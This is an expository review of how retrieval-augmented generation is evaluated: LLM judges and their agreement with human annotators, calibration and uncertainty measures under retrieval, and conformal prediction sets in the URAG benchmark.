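The main argument for judge models is that they are cheap. RT4CHART makes many calls to GPT-4o mini for each answer and still costs only about one cent per answer. RAGTruth's annotators earned $25 an hour, so one cent paid for about a second and a half of their time. A company that wants to retest its system after every change can't realistically hire annotators each time.

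Simple judges also do fairly well. The detector that got 69.4% on TRIVIA+ was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt and no examples. On RAGTruth it did worse than the trained Mistral detector, with 61.7% against 67.1%. But it did better on long documents, with an F1 of 62% against 50% on TRIVIA+ contexts of more than 5,000 characters.

How far a judge agrees with people depends on how one measures agreement. Many researchers use Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

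κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash agreed 81% of the time on whether an answer gave any sign of having left something out. Kappa was only 0.25, which implies that they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance.

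*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison on RAG answers, had three people and 54 judge models score 1,994 answers as right, partly right or wrong. The average kappa between two people was 0.801. Half of the models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other, or slightly better, including GPT-4.5 (0.806) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.768). But the people and models all had a reference answer to compare with, so the study tested how well they judge correctness. Checking faithfulness means searching the retrieved passages for support, which is often harder.

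Smaller studies that did test faithfulness give mixed results. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares three LLM judges, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, with two human annotators who checked whether sources supported claims. The judges agreed with one annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of claims and with the other on 90.1% to 95.0%. The annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both checked. Part of the disagreement was about strictness. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator had accepted, apparently because it rated them as overstated.

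For *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts gave 50 answers a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.96 with each other and 0.83 with a GPT-5.1 judge's scores. But correlation doesn't show whether a judge is consistently too harsh. Han and colleagues describe a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low and gets a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. When GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored another 80 answers, their scores were within 0.10 of each other for only 66% of the answers.

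Many papers check their judge even less thoroughly. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) compared a Llama-3-8B judge with one expert on 300 answers, and the two agreed on whether the answer was correct 90% of the time. Because it used only one expert, it could not measure how often two experts would agree on the same answers.

Judges do much worse on cases chosen to be hard. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 750 summaries by ten models, mostly ones on which popular detectors disagreed. Eleven people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled them. The best detector, RAGAS with GPT-4o, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on hallucinated and faithful summaries) of 62%, where guessing would give 50%. When Tamber and colleagues left out the summaries whose labels were debatable, the best ordinary judge, o3-mini, still got only 68.8%. It reached 84.0%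 when they showed it how people had labelled the other nine summaries of the same article. Vectara uses this method, called FaithJudge, for one of its leaderboards, but it works only for articles whose summaries people have already labelled.

Using human agreement as the target is also a problem. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people who give a whole summary one label don't really apply the rule that a single unsupported sentence makes it unfaithful. They had five open models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, check every sentence in four summarisation benchmarks, then compared the human labels with each summary's worst sentence score and its average score. The labels matched the average better than the worst score for all five models on two of the benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

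Model errors alone could explain this, since one false alarm changes the worst score much more than the average. To check, a person reviewed sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful. Depending on the benchmark, between 50% and 89% of these sentences were unfaithful, with the highest share in HaluEval (24 of 27). The samples are small, but they suggest that a judge can agree well with people partly by being as lenient as they are.

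### Shared mistakes and favouritism

Benchmark makers often use several judges so that one can correct another, but this works only if the judges make different mistakes. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tests judges on choosing the better of two answers in several languages. When one of five judges got a comparison wrong, another got it wrong too 69% of the time. Some of this overlap is chance, because the task was hard and only Gemini 2.5 Pro was right more than 66% of the time. But judges from different model families agreed about as much as judges from the same family, so picking models from different companies may not help much. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among three FaithJudge models scored 80.7%, below the 84.0% o3-mini scored alone.

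Judges may also favour models like themselves, as Jacovi and colleagues found when they built FACTS Grounding. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports this for all four open model families it covers (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), even after controlling for answer quality and length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. When the researchers removed their list of grading criteria to test whether it had caused this, seven of the eight judges still favoured their own answers.

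The evidence is mixed. In *Remembered as Brief*, GPT-5.6 Luna graded answers from GPT-6 Luna, a model of the same family, more harshly than Qwen3.8 Flash did, and the gap between the two judges was larger than for any other model's answers. The judges checked whether particular facts appeared in an answer. This task probably leaves less room for taste than ranking whole answers, and it is closer to what a faithfulness judge should do.

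A judge's accuracy also depends on the wording of its prompt. On RAGTruth's summaries, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 85.1% across the three prompts that Tamber and colleagues tried. No single prompt seems to work best everywhere. On FaithBench, Bao and colleagues found that a simple prompt beat a step-by-step one from FACTS with all four OpenAI models they tested. Tamber and colleagues found that the best prompt for GPT-4o on RAGTruth's summaries was the worst of the three on FaithBench, although that benchmark's hard cases had been picked partly using GPT-4o with that prompt. In *PRIMEAPE*, the same judge came first with all three prompts in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and grading criterion.

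The most serious problem is circularity. A benchmark maker can use similar models to write the questions, answer them and grade the answers, with no outside check on the result. Some datasets come close to this. HalluRAG, which *CORTEX* uses alongside RAGTruth, gets its hallucination labels from GPT-4o rather than people.

Chen and colleagues replaced the human test labels in TRIVIA+ with labels from a judge model that was right 74.9% of the time. A detector that used much the same prompt as the judge, with three worked examples added, had an F1 of 69.2% on the human labels and 92.9% on the judge's labels. Its score rose because it shared the judge's mistakes, which now counted as correct answers. The trained Mistral detector was less similar to the judge, and its F1 rose only from 66.3% to 70.8%.

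### When careful annotators disagree

Some disagreements are plainly mistakes. Anyone who rereads the article about the illness will accept that there weren't 100 passengers. Others are harder to settle, such as the label Yu and colleagues added to an answer that called Turkey a common route to Syria, when the article had said only that it was the easiest place to enter from. A careful reader could defend adding the label or leaving it out. Its category, unsupported generalisation, accounts for 39% of the newly marked stretches of text.

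Letting annotators see each other's evidence can help separate oversights from real differences of judgment. On FaithBench, first-round agreement was sometimes no better than chance, even though most annotators were specialists. After they discussed their differences, Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, reached 0.749 for clearly faithful and clearly bad summaries. Many of the early disagreements must therefore have been oversights, although some annotators may have given in despite being encouraged to hold their ground.

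Discussion didn't settle everything. FaithBench has a "benign" label for unsupported claims that a reader would accept, for example because they are true, and a "questionable" label for cases where the answer depends on whom one asks. When Bao and colleagues treated "questionable" as a separate category, agreement was only 0.582. How one counts these cases also changes which models look best:

| Share of summaries with a hallucination (rank among ten models) | Clearly bad only | Plus questionable | Plus questionable and benign |
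|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% (1st) | 53% (joint 1st) | 67% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 53% (joint 1st) | 61% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% (joint 3rd) | 61% (4th) | 83% (7th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls to seventh mostly because it often added benign information that wasn't in the article. Whether these additions are a fault depends on what the summary is for.

A benchmark should treat labeling mistakes and real ambiguity differently. When a label is wrong, the benchmark's maintainers should correct it, publish a new version and rescore previously tested detectors, since the rankings may change. When careful people still disagree after seeing the same evidence, a majority vote hides the disagreement, so it would be better to mark the case as disputed, publish the individual votes, and report scores with and without such cases.

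RAGTruth's annotators counted unsupported claims as hallucinations even if they might be true, such as a statement that a restaurant takes credit cards, but tagged them separately so that users could count them differently. They also tagged cases in which a model had treated an empty data field as "no".

Mixing disputed cases with clear ones can make benchmark scores misleading. *Verifying the Verifiers* collected ambiguous examples from several benchmarks into a separate set, on which the small Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than o1. The paper suggests that scores on this set may have been low because each benchmark labelled borderline cases in its own way. If so, a model can do well on such cases by happening to share the annotators' conventions, even if it is worse at checking facts.

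## What happens to a model's confidence when documents are added?

A RAG system would be easier to use if it showed which answers to double-check. To a question about the Bob Marley museum, it might answer "1986, 80% sure". Researchers can't test that 80% on one answer, because the date is either right or wrong. They therefore collect many answers, label each one correct or incorrect, and compare the labels with the confidence scores. The labels usually come from comparing short answers with a reference, so these tests measure factual correctness, not faithfulness.

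In the experiments below, models often became more confident when given a passage, whether or not it helped. Ideally, their confidence would rise if the passage helped and otherwise stay the same. Most of the models tested were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2025. Larger or newer models may behave differently.

### Measuring confidence with ECE and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. The tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

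ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is one group of answers, acc is the share of that group that is correct, conf is the group's average confidence, and N is the total number of answers across all groups. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten groups and treats an ECE above 0.25 as unsatisfactory, a threshold taken from earlier work.

AUROC measures whether confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half:

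AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Suppose two systems answer the same ten questions and both get the same six right.

| | Confidence in each of the 6 correct answers | Confidence in each of the 4 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| **System B** | 95% | 85% | 0.37 | 1 |

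System A is perfectly calibrated because it is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. But a user can't tell which four answers in ten are wrong, and no confidence cutoff would help. System B is 95% confident in its correct answers and 85% confident in its wrong ones, which gives it a poor expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. Yet an engineer could make System B useful by flagging every answer below 90% confidence, since those are the wrong ones.

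ECE also changes when accuracy changes, even if confidence doesn't. A model that always reports 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.6 if it gets 30% of questions right and 0.3 if it gets 60% right. Retrieval could therefore halve the model's ECE while its AUROC stayed at 0.5, because its confidence would still be the same for right and wrong answers.

### Where confidence scores come from

The confidence measure that needs the least computation uses the probability the model already assigns to each token it writes. Software can combine these probabilities into a score for the whole answer. Multiplying them penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for five tokens and 0.12 for twenty. Researchers therefore often use an average, or perplexity, a related measure that also adjusts for length.

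*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored answers from LLaMA3-8B-Instruct by their average token probability. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, with documents included in the prompts. Accuracy tended to rise with the score, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.318 and many wrong answers scored above 0.8.

Token probabilities depend on wording as well as meaning. A model may divide its probability between "1986" and "It opened in 1986", which makes it look less sure than it is. Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and measuring how widely the probability is spread across the groups:

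SE = −Σₘ Pₘ log Pₘ

Pₘ is group m's share of the probability. Semantic entropy is 0 if ten samples all mean 1986, and about 0.69 if the probability is split equally between 1986 and 1987.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2025) uses this formula. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) instead averages −log P over the groups, without first scaling the probabilities to add up to 1. The result generally isn't 0 even when all the samples agree, so semantic entropy values from the two papers aren't comparable.

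Other measures don't use probabilities, only the similarity between the sampled answers. One of them, EigV, is roughly the number of different meanings among the answers. With ten samples, it is 1 if they all agree and 10 if no two are alike. These measures work on commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available, but the tester has to pay for ten answers instead of one.

Researchers can also ask the model to assess its own answer. In a method called P(True), they show the model its answer and ask whether it is true, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "True". Or the model can state a percentage along with its answer, which requires no sampling and no access to its internals. A prediction set instead expresses uncertainty by listing several candidate answers.

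Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata compared several confidence signals on three models, each given five retrieved passages per question. They also trained a small model to predict how useful each passage would be to the answering model. Its training data recorded whether the answering model got a question right when it was given only that passage, and how strongly the passage supported the answer. The confidence score is the highest predicted usefulness among the five passages.

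| Average AUROC over six question sets | Gemma2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| P(True) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Predicted passage usefulness | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy clearly beat perplexity on Gemma but not on Llama, so a ranking of signals on one model may not hold for another. Predicted usefulness had its largest advantage on questions about things that don't exist, where its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.82 and the other signals in the table scored between 0.51 and 0.68. But Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a separate predictor for each model and question set, which gave this method information the others lacked.

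### What "probably" is worth

Many chatbots express doubt with phrases such as "I believe" or "probably". Calculating ECE requires numbers, and readers disagree about what number "probably" stands for. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents the confidence of a hedged answer as a beta distribution, with parameters α and β, fitted to readers' estimates. The distribution's mean shows how sure the answer sounds, and its concentration, α + β, shows how closely readers agree.

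They then measure how much a reader would have to revise this distribution after learning whether the answer was correct:

FD = (α + β) × KL(revised ‖ original)

KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In "Faithfulness Divergence" (FD), "faithfulness" is unrelated to retrieved context. FD penalizes a wrong answer most when readers agree that it sounded certain. Among Llama-3.1-8B's confident-sounding wrong answers, average FD was 2.93 where readers agreed closely and 0.49 where they didn't, although the answers in the second group also sounded somewhat less sure.

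The "retrieval" in the paper's title means looking up hedging phrases. The system estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, finds phrases that convey about that much confidence, and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. On five open models, including Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B, this reduced a version of expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 58%.

However, the "readers" were three small language models, all of them also among the five models tested. GPT-OSS-20B, another of the five, both rewrote the answers and graded whether they were correct. Yeh and colleagues compared their artificial readers with human ratings, but a benchmark for hedged answers would still need to decide whose interpretation of words like "probably" to use as the standard.

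### Even a random passage can make a model look surer

Soudani and colleagues tested seven uncertainty measures on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Four used token probabilities: ordinary entropy, semantic entropy, and a version of each that gives more weight to important words. The other three, including EigV, measured agreement among ten sampled answers. Each model answered about 3,000 questions from each of three sets, first without documents and then with different kinds of passage, including the right one and a random one from the collection.

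The table shows average EigV, which is roughly the number of different meanings among the ten answers.

| | No passage | Random passage | Right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 3.06 | 2.48 | 1.21 |
| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 2.52 | 2.21 | 1.68 |
| Llama 2, PopQA | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 2.83 | 1.49 | 1.37 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 2.04 | 1.65 | 1.41 |
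| Mistral, PopQA | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

On PopQA, which asks about relatively obscure people and things, Mistral gave about four different answers in ten tries when it had no passage. With either the right passage or a random one, it gave nearly the same answer every time, so anyone using EigV as a confidence score would have trusted both sets of answers equally.

In every test by Soudani and colleagues, adding any context lowered uncertainty on all three agreement measures. They conclude that any context lowers measured uncertainty, but the token-based measures have exceptions. On TriviaQA, for example, a random passage raised Llama 2's ordinary entropy from 1.14 to 1.42.

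Part of the drop may also come from the prompt. Prompts with a passage asked for an answer of at most ten tokens, while those without one set no limit, and shorter answers have less room to vary. The length limit can't explain why random and right passages gave the same result for Mistral on PopQA, because both used the same prompt.

In another of their tests, average EigV rose slightly, from 1.22 to 1.45, when Mistral kept its original answer despite a random passage. The overall drop must therefore come from questions on which it changed its answer. Perhaps it kept repeating a refusal or a name from the passage, either of which an agreement measure would score as near-certainty.

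Confidence also became less useful for spotting errors. For most combinations of measure and retriever, AUROC was lower with retrieved passages than without any, except when the model received the right passage.

### Five rules for how confidence should change

Soudani and colleagues propose five axioms, or rules that a good uncertainty measure should satisfy, to explain these failures. Here they are for the museum question, using the *Gleaner* report that gives the correct year.

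| Answer without a passage | Passage | Answer with the passage | Uncertainty should... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | *Gleaner* report | 1986 | fall |
| 1987 | *Gleaner* report | 1987 | rise |
| 1987 | *Gleaner* report | 1986 | be lower for the new answer |
| 1986 | *Gleaner* report | 1987 | be higher for the new answer |
| 1986 | A page about cellos | 1986 | stay about the same |

The axioms assume that the passages are true and don't contradict each other on the question. The third and fourth axioms then follow from the idea that a true answer should have lower uncertainty than a false one. Soudani and colleagues justify the other three by intuition.

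The measures mostly satisfied the first and third axioms, which require uncertainty to fall, but mostly failed the second and fourth, which require it to rise. When Llama 2 gave the same wrong answer on PopQA after retrieved passages were added, average uncertainty, as measured by EigV, fell from 2.09 to 1.27. It rose, as the second axiom requires, in only 7% of these cases.

In this test, Soudani and colleagues treated every wrong answer as contradicted by the passages because they assumed the passages were true. Some passages may instead have been irrelevant, but a second version of the test, which used an entailment classifier to look for contradictions, gave similar results.

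They also derive a correction that multiplies the original uncertainty U by a factor:

corrected U = (k₄ − α) × U, where α = k₁E + k₂R₁ + k₃R₂

E measures how similar the answers with and without the passage are, R₁ how well the passage supports the old answer, and R₂ how well it supports the new one. All three range from 0 to 1. The best version used MiniCheck to measure support, with k₁ = k₂ = 0.05, k₃ = 0.90 and k₄ = 1.20. When the answer stays the same, the factor is 0.2 if the passage fully supports it and 1.15 if the passage doesn't support it at all.

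Soudani and colleagues tried this on four of the measures, using passages retrieved by Contriever. On Llama 2, AUROC rose by an average of 0.07, and EigV on Natural Questions improved from 0.64 to 0.74. The average gain on Mistral was about half as large, and semantic entropy on TriviaQA got slightly worse.

The second axiom still failed most of the time. The correction can raise uncertainty by at most 20%, which often isn't enough to undo the drop the passages caused. In the PopQA example, it raises uncertainty by 15%, from 1.27 to 1.46, still well below the original 2.09. Across both models, uncertainty rose in only 11% to 50% of the cases where it should have.

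Since k₃ is by far the largest weight on the evidence, most of the adjustment comes from checking whether the passage supports the new answer, so the corrected score partly measures faithfulness. This works well as long as the passages are true. But if a model repeated the made-up story about the hot-dog champion, the correction would cut its uncertainty by up to 80%.

### How retrieval noise affects stated confidence

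Liu and colleagues studied the confidence percentages that models state with their answers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The questions came from Natural Questions and three other datasets whose questions often require several reasoning steps. With three passages retrieved from Wikipedia, average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and retriever. It stayed above 0.4 with each of three prompting styles.

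With the same simple prompt, retrieval still lowered average ECE, from 0.54–0.68 without passages to 0.42–0.55 with them. Higher accuracy probably explains part of this, as with the model that always reports 90%. But AUROC also rose in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 0.08, so the reported percentages seem to have become slightly more informative.

This seems to contradict Soudani and colleagues' finding, but they tested older models and didn't ask the models to state their confidence. Liu and colleagues describe the earlier result as an increase in ECE, although it was a decrease in AUROC.

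To test the effect of noise, Liu and colleagues gave models the right passage, either alone or with two written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The added passages were irrelevant, related but unhelpful, or false. The results below are averages over the four question sets and three positions for the right passage.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B: ECE | Llama-3.1-8B: AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: AUROC |
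|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage only | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Plus two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Plus two related but unhelpful | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Plus two false | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

False passages did by far the most damage. On the two question sets for which Liu and colleagues plot average confidence, the models were about as confident with false passages as with the right passage alone, even though they made many more mistakes. Irrelevant and unhelpful passages made the models more confident, perhaps because the models had more text to draw on.

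The test with false passages is harsh, because the model gets two false passages and only one true one. On yes-or-no questions, both false passages support the same wrong answer. Llama's AUROC on these questions was between 0.29 and 0.40, which means it was usually more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. A person who had only those three passages might well make the same mistake.

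### Training models to be less overconfident

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 2,000 of its own responses. For each question, they sampled 16 responses, kept those that classified the passages correctly and followed a set of rules for dealing with noise, and chose the one whose confidence best matched whether it was right.

On a test set with artificial noise, average ECE fell for all four models:

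| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

All four were still above the 0.25 threshold. The improvement carried over to ordinary retrieved passages, where Llama's ECE with Contriever fell from 0.47 to 0.19. But Llama, whose calibration improved the most, lost about 5 percentage points of accuracy, while the other three models gained 1 to 2 points.

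Zhang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, with confidence measured from token probabilities. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. Half the squared gap between confidence and correctness (1 or 0) was then subtracted, so a wrong answer scored −1.41 at 90% confidence and −1.05 at 30%. Across two models and three question sets, average ECE fell by 30.8%. Training also rewarded the model for abstaining when most of its other attempts at a question were wrong. ECE covered only the questions the model answered, so some of the improvement could come from skipping hard ones.

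### How sure should a model be when a passage contradicts it?

Soudani et al. and Liu et al. agree that irrelevant passages shouldn't affect a model's confidence. A benchmark could test this now by asking each question with and without an irrelevant passage. The two groups disagree about what should happen to confidence when the evidence conflicts with the model's answer.

Suppose a model answers 1987 with 70% confidence without retrieval. It is then given a passage that gives the year as 1986, but it still answers 1987. Under the second axiom, its uncertainty should rise. *NOVA*'s "Conflict Independence" rule applies whenever at least one passage is false, and requires roughly the same answer and confidence as without retrieval. If the 1986 passage is false, the model's confidence should therefore stay at about 70%.

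The disagreement comes from different assumptions about the passages. Soudani and colleagues assume that the passages are true, so they treat a contradiction as proof of an error. Liu and colleagues assume that the model often can't tell which source is right, so it should ignore conflicting evidence. They acknowledge that the passages may be correct and the model's knowledge out of date, and they present the rule as a cautious guard against overconfidence.

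Both positions fit into one calculation. Let p be the model's confidence without retrieval and r the chance that the passage is right. If there are only two possible dates, and the passage's errors are independent of the model's, then the model's confidence in its original answer after a contradiction should be:

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

| Chance that the passage is right | Confidence in 1987, starting from 70% |
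|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 21% |
| 50% | 70% |

Soudani and colleagues assume the case in the first row. The last row matches the fallback rule, because a passage as likely to be wrong as right provides no information. Most real collections probably fall in between. A hospital's current guidelines may be close to the top of the table, and a random blog much further down.

Liu and colleagues gave their models narrower instructions than the formal rule. A model should use its own knowledge if two or more passages contradict each other, but follow the passage if only one answers the question. This is more practical, since a model can't easily recognise a false passage when it has nothing to compare it with. It also means the fine-tuned model should switch to 1986 in the museum example, whether or not the passage is true.

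Falling back on the model's own knowledge can also conflict with faithfulness. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the question is which planet an alien from *The Simpsons* comes from. The true passage gives Rigel VII, and two false ones give Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. The original Llama-3.1-8B answered Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. After fine-tuning, it identified the contradiction and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence. The low confidence was appropriate and would improve a calibration score, but the answer would count as a hallucination in a faithfulness score because no passage mentions Xenon Prime.

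When a benchmark scores confidence under conflicting evidence, its designers have to decide how trustworthy the passages are. Suppose it includes 100 cases like the museum example, and a model keeps its original answer and its 70% confidence in all of them. If every passage is true, all 100 answers are wrong and ECE is 0.70. If the passages come from a source that is right only half the time, about 70 of the answers are right and ECE is close to 0. The designers could tell the model how reliable the source is, or report results separately for reliable and unreliable collections. If they mix reliable and unreliable collections without saying so, the ranking will depend partly on how many false passages they included.

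## Can uncertainty be compared across retrieval systems?

Suppose a company is choosing between two RAG systems. One system's answer comes with a stated confidence of 80%, and the other's has a semantic entropy of 0.69. Both numbers express uncertainty, but they don't show which system is more certain. Even two stated percentages may not be comparable, because one model may be better calibrated than the other.

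Conformal prediction is a statistical method that makes such scores comparable by turning them into prediction sets, groups of candidate answers built to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If one system needs a single candidate per question to reach 90% and another needs three, the first has less uncertainty. The URAG benchmark, released in March 2026, uses this idea to compare RAG methods.

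### How to build a prediction set

Take a multiple-choice question for which the system gives each option a probability. The tester first needs calibration questions, which have known answers and play no part in the final test. A nonconformity score then measures how badly an answer fits. The simplest version, called LAC, is one minus the option's probability:

s(x, c) = 1 − p(c)

Here x is the question and c is one of the options. If the system gives the true answer a probability of 70%, that answer scores 0.30.

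The tester scores the true answer to each of the n calibration questions, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q, where α is the acceptable error rate. With 99 questions and an error rate of 10%, that is the 90th score. For a new question, the prediction set contains every option that scores no higher than the threshold:

C(x) = { c : s(x, c) ≤ q }

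This works because the new question brings the number of true-answer scores to 100. If it is the same kind of question as the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The coverage guarantee follows:

P(true answer is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires the calibration and test questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution would be the same in any order. Drawing both at random from the same pool meets this requirement. Calibrating on trivia and then answering hospital questions can break the guarantee, and so can changing the document collection after calibration.

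Suppose the threshold is 0.85, so that the set includes every option with a probability of at least 15%. Here are four possible responses to the question of when the Bob Marley museum opened:

| | 1985 | 1986 (true) | 1987 | 1988 | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Confident and right** | 5% | 80% | 10% | 5% | 1986 |
| **Torn between two years** | 8% | 42% | 38% | 12% | 1986, 1987 |
| **Almost guessing** | 22% | 28% | 27% | 23% | All four |
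| **Confident and wrong** | 2% | 5% | 91% | 2% | 1987 |

A confident wrong answer produces a set containing only that answer, just as a confident right answer does. The guarantee allows this because it applies to the average over many questions, and up to 10% of the sets may leave out the correct answer. A small set therefore doesn't show that a particular answer is right.

Each system can have its own threshold, which makes the prediction sets comparable. If a less confident system moved every probability in the table halfway towards 25%, its threshold would move from 15% to 20% and its prediction sets would stay the same.

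Another score, APS, adds an option's probability to those of all other options that are at least as likely. In the "confident and right" row, 1986 scores 0.80 and 1987 scores 0.90. With an APS threshold of 0.95, the set would contain both years. APS usually gives larger sets than LAC, and URAG reports the average set size under the two methods.

### Turning open questions into multiple choice

*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) turns eight datasets from five fields into multiple-choice tests because the probability of a free-text answer depends on its wording.

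| Dataset | Field | Task | Wrong options | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer | Healthcare | Check a health claim | The other two of three verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information | 667 |
| SciFact | Research | Check a scientific claim | Same verdicts | 187 |
| DialFact | General text | Check a claim from a conversation | Same verdicts | 1,000 |
| ODEX | Code | Complete a short Python function | Code from similar examples | 219 |
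| LCA | Code | Choose the message that describes a code change | Messages from similar examples | 82 |
| CRAG | General text | Answer factual questions | Written by a model | 1,149 |
| NewsSum | General text | Choose the accurate news summary | Distorted summaries | 475 |
| OlympiadBench | Mathematics | Solve competition problems | Plausible wrong results | 329 |

For CRAG, Google's Gemini wrote the wrong options. Each had to be false, plausible and of the same type as the right answer, so if the right answer was a person's name, the wrong ones were names too. Gemini also wrote a fake document supporting each false answer. An entailment classifier then checked whether the right answer implied at least one of the wrong ones, and if it didn't, Gemini tried again. The share of CRAG questions that passed this check rose from 31% with a simple prompt to 96% after three rounds with more detailed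 prompts. Human annotators checked the final questions.

The entailment check is a strange way to find wrong answers, because any option that the right answer really implies is also true. If the right answer is "May 1986", for example, "the 1980s" is also correct. Classifiers make mistakes, so most options that pass are probably only similar to the right answer, but annotators have to remove the ones that are true.

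The conversion can also let a model guess the answer from the format of the options. In one sample question, about which films make up the *Chronicles of Narnia* series, the right option is a full sentence, while the three wrong ones are bare lists of titles.

### Equal accuracy, different set sizes

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight RAG methods. Naive RAG puts the ten best passages into one prompt. Fusion searches with several versions of the question, HyDE searches for passages that resemble a made-up answer, and RAPTOR also searches summaries of related passages. RAT revises its reasoning as it retrieves more text, and Self-RAG decides whether to retrieve anything. REPLUG runs the model once per passage and takes a weighted average of the resulting probabilities. FiD also reads the passages separately but combines them while writing the answer. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small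 open model from 2024, for every method except FiD, which used the older T5.

The model had to answer with a letter, and the researchers used the probabilities of the available letters. They aimed for 90% coverage. These are some of the results on ODEX, the Python test:

| | Accuracy | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.66 |
| Naive RAG | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.69 |
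| REPLUG | 0.86 | 0.97 | 3.50 |

Naive RAG and REPLUG got the same share of questions right, but REPLUG's sets were about twice as large. They included an average of 3.50 of the four options per question, so they ruled out few answers.

However, REPLUG also had higher coverage, and raising coverage requires larger sets. REPLUG's top choice alone covers 86% of questions. By a rough calculation, adding other options at random would bring coverage to 92%, the same as Naive RAG's, at an average set size of about 2.3. At equal coverage, the gap in set size between the two methods could therefore be about 0.6 instead of 1.8.

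The reason for REPLUG's large sets isn't clear. Nguyen and colleagues point out that combining probabilities from separate passages makes REPLUG underconfident. But a threshold fitted to REPLUG should correct for that if the effect is the same on every question. They mention only Naive RAG when describing the thresholds, so they may have applied its thresholds to every method. If they did, the set sizes partly reflect how evenly each method spreads its probabilities.

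Retrieval made little difference on ODEX because the model could already answer most of the questions without it. On LCA, Naive RAG raised accuracy from 0.21 to 0.76 and reduced the average set size from 4.64 to 2.46. No method was best on every task. HyDE and Naive RAG tied with RAPTOR on DialFact, while RAT was the most accurate in mathematics.

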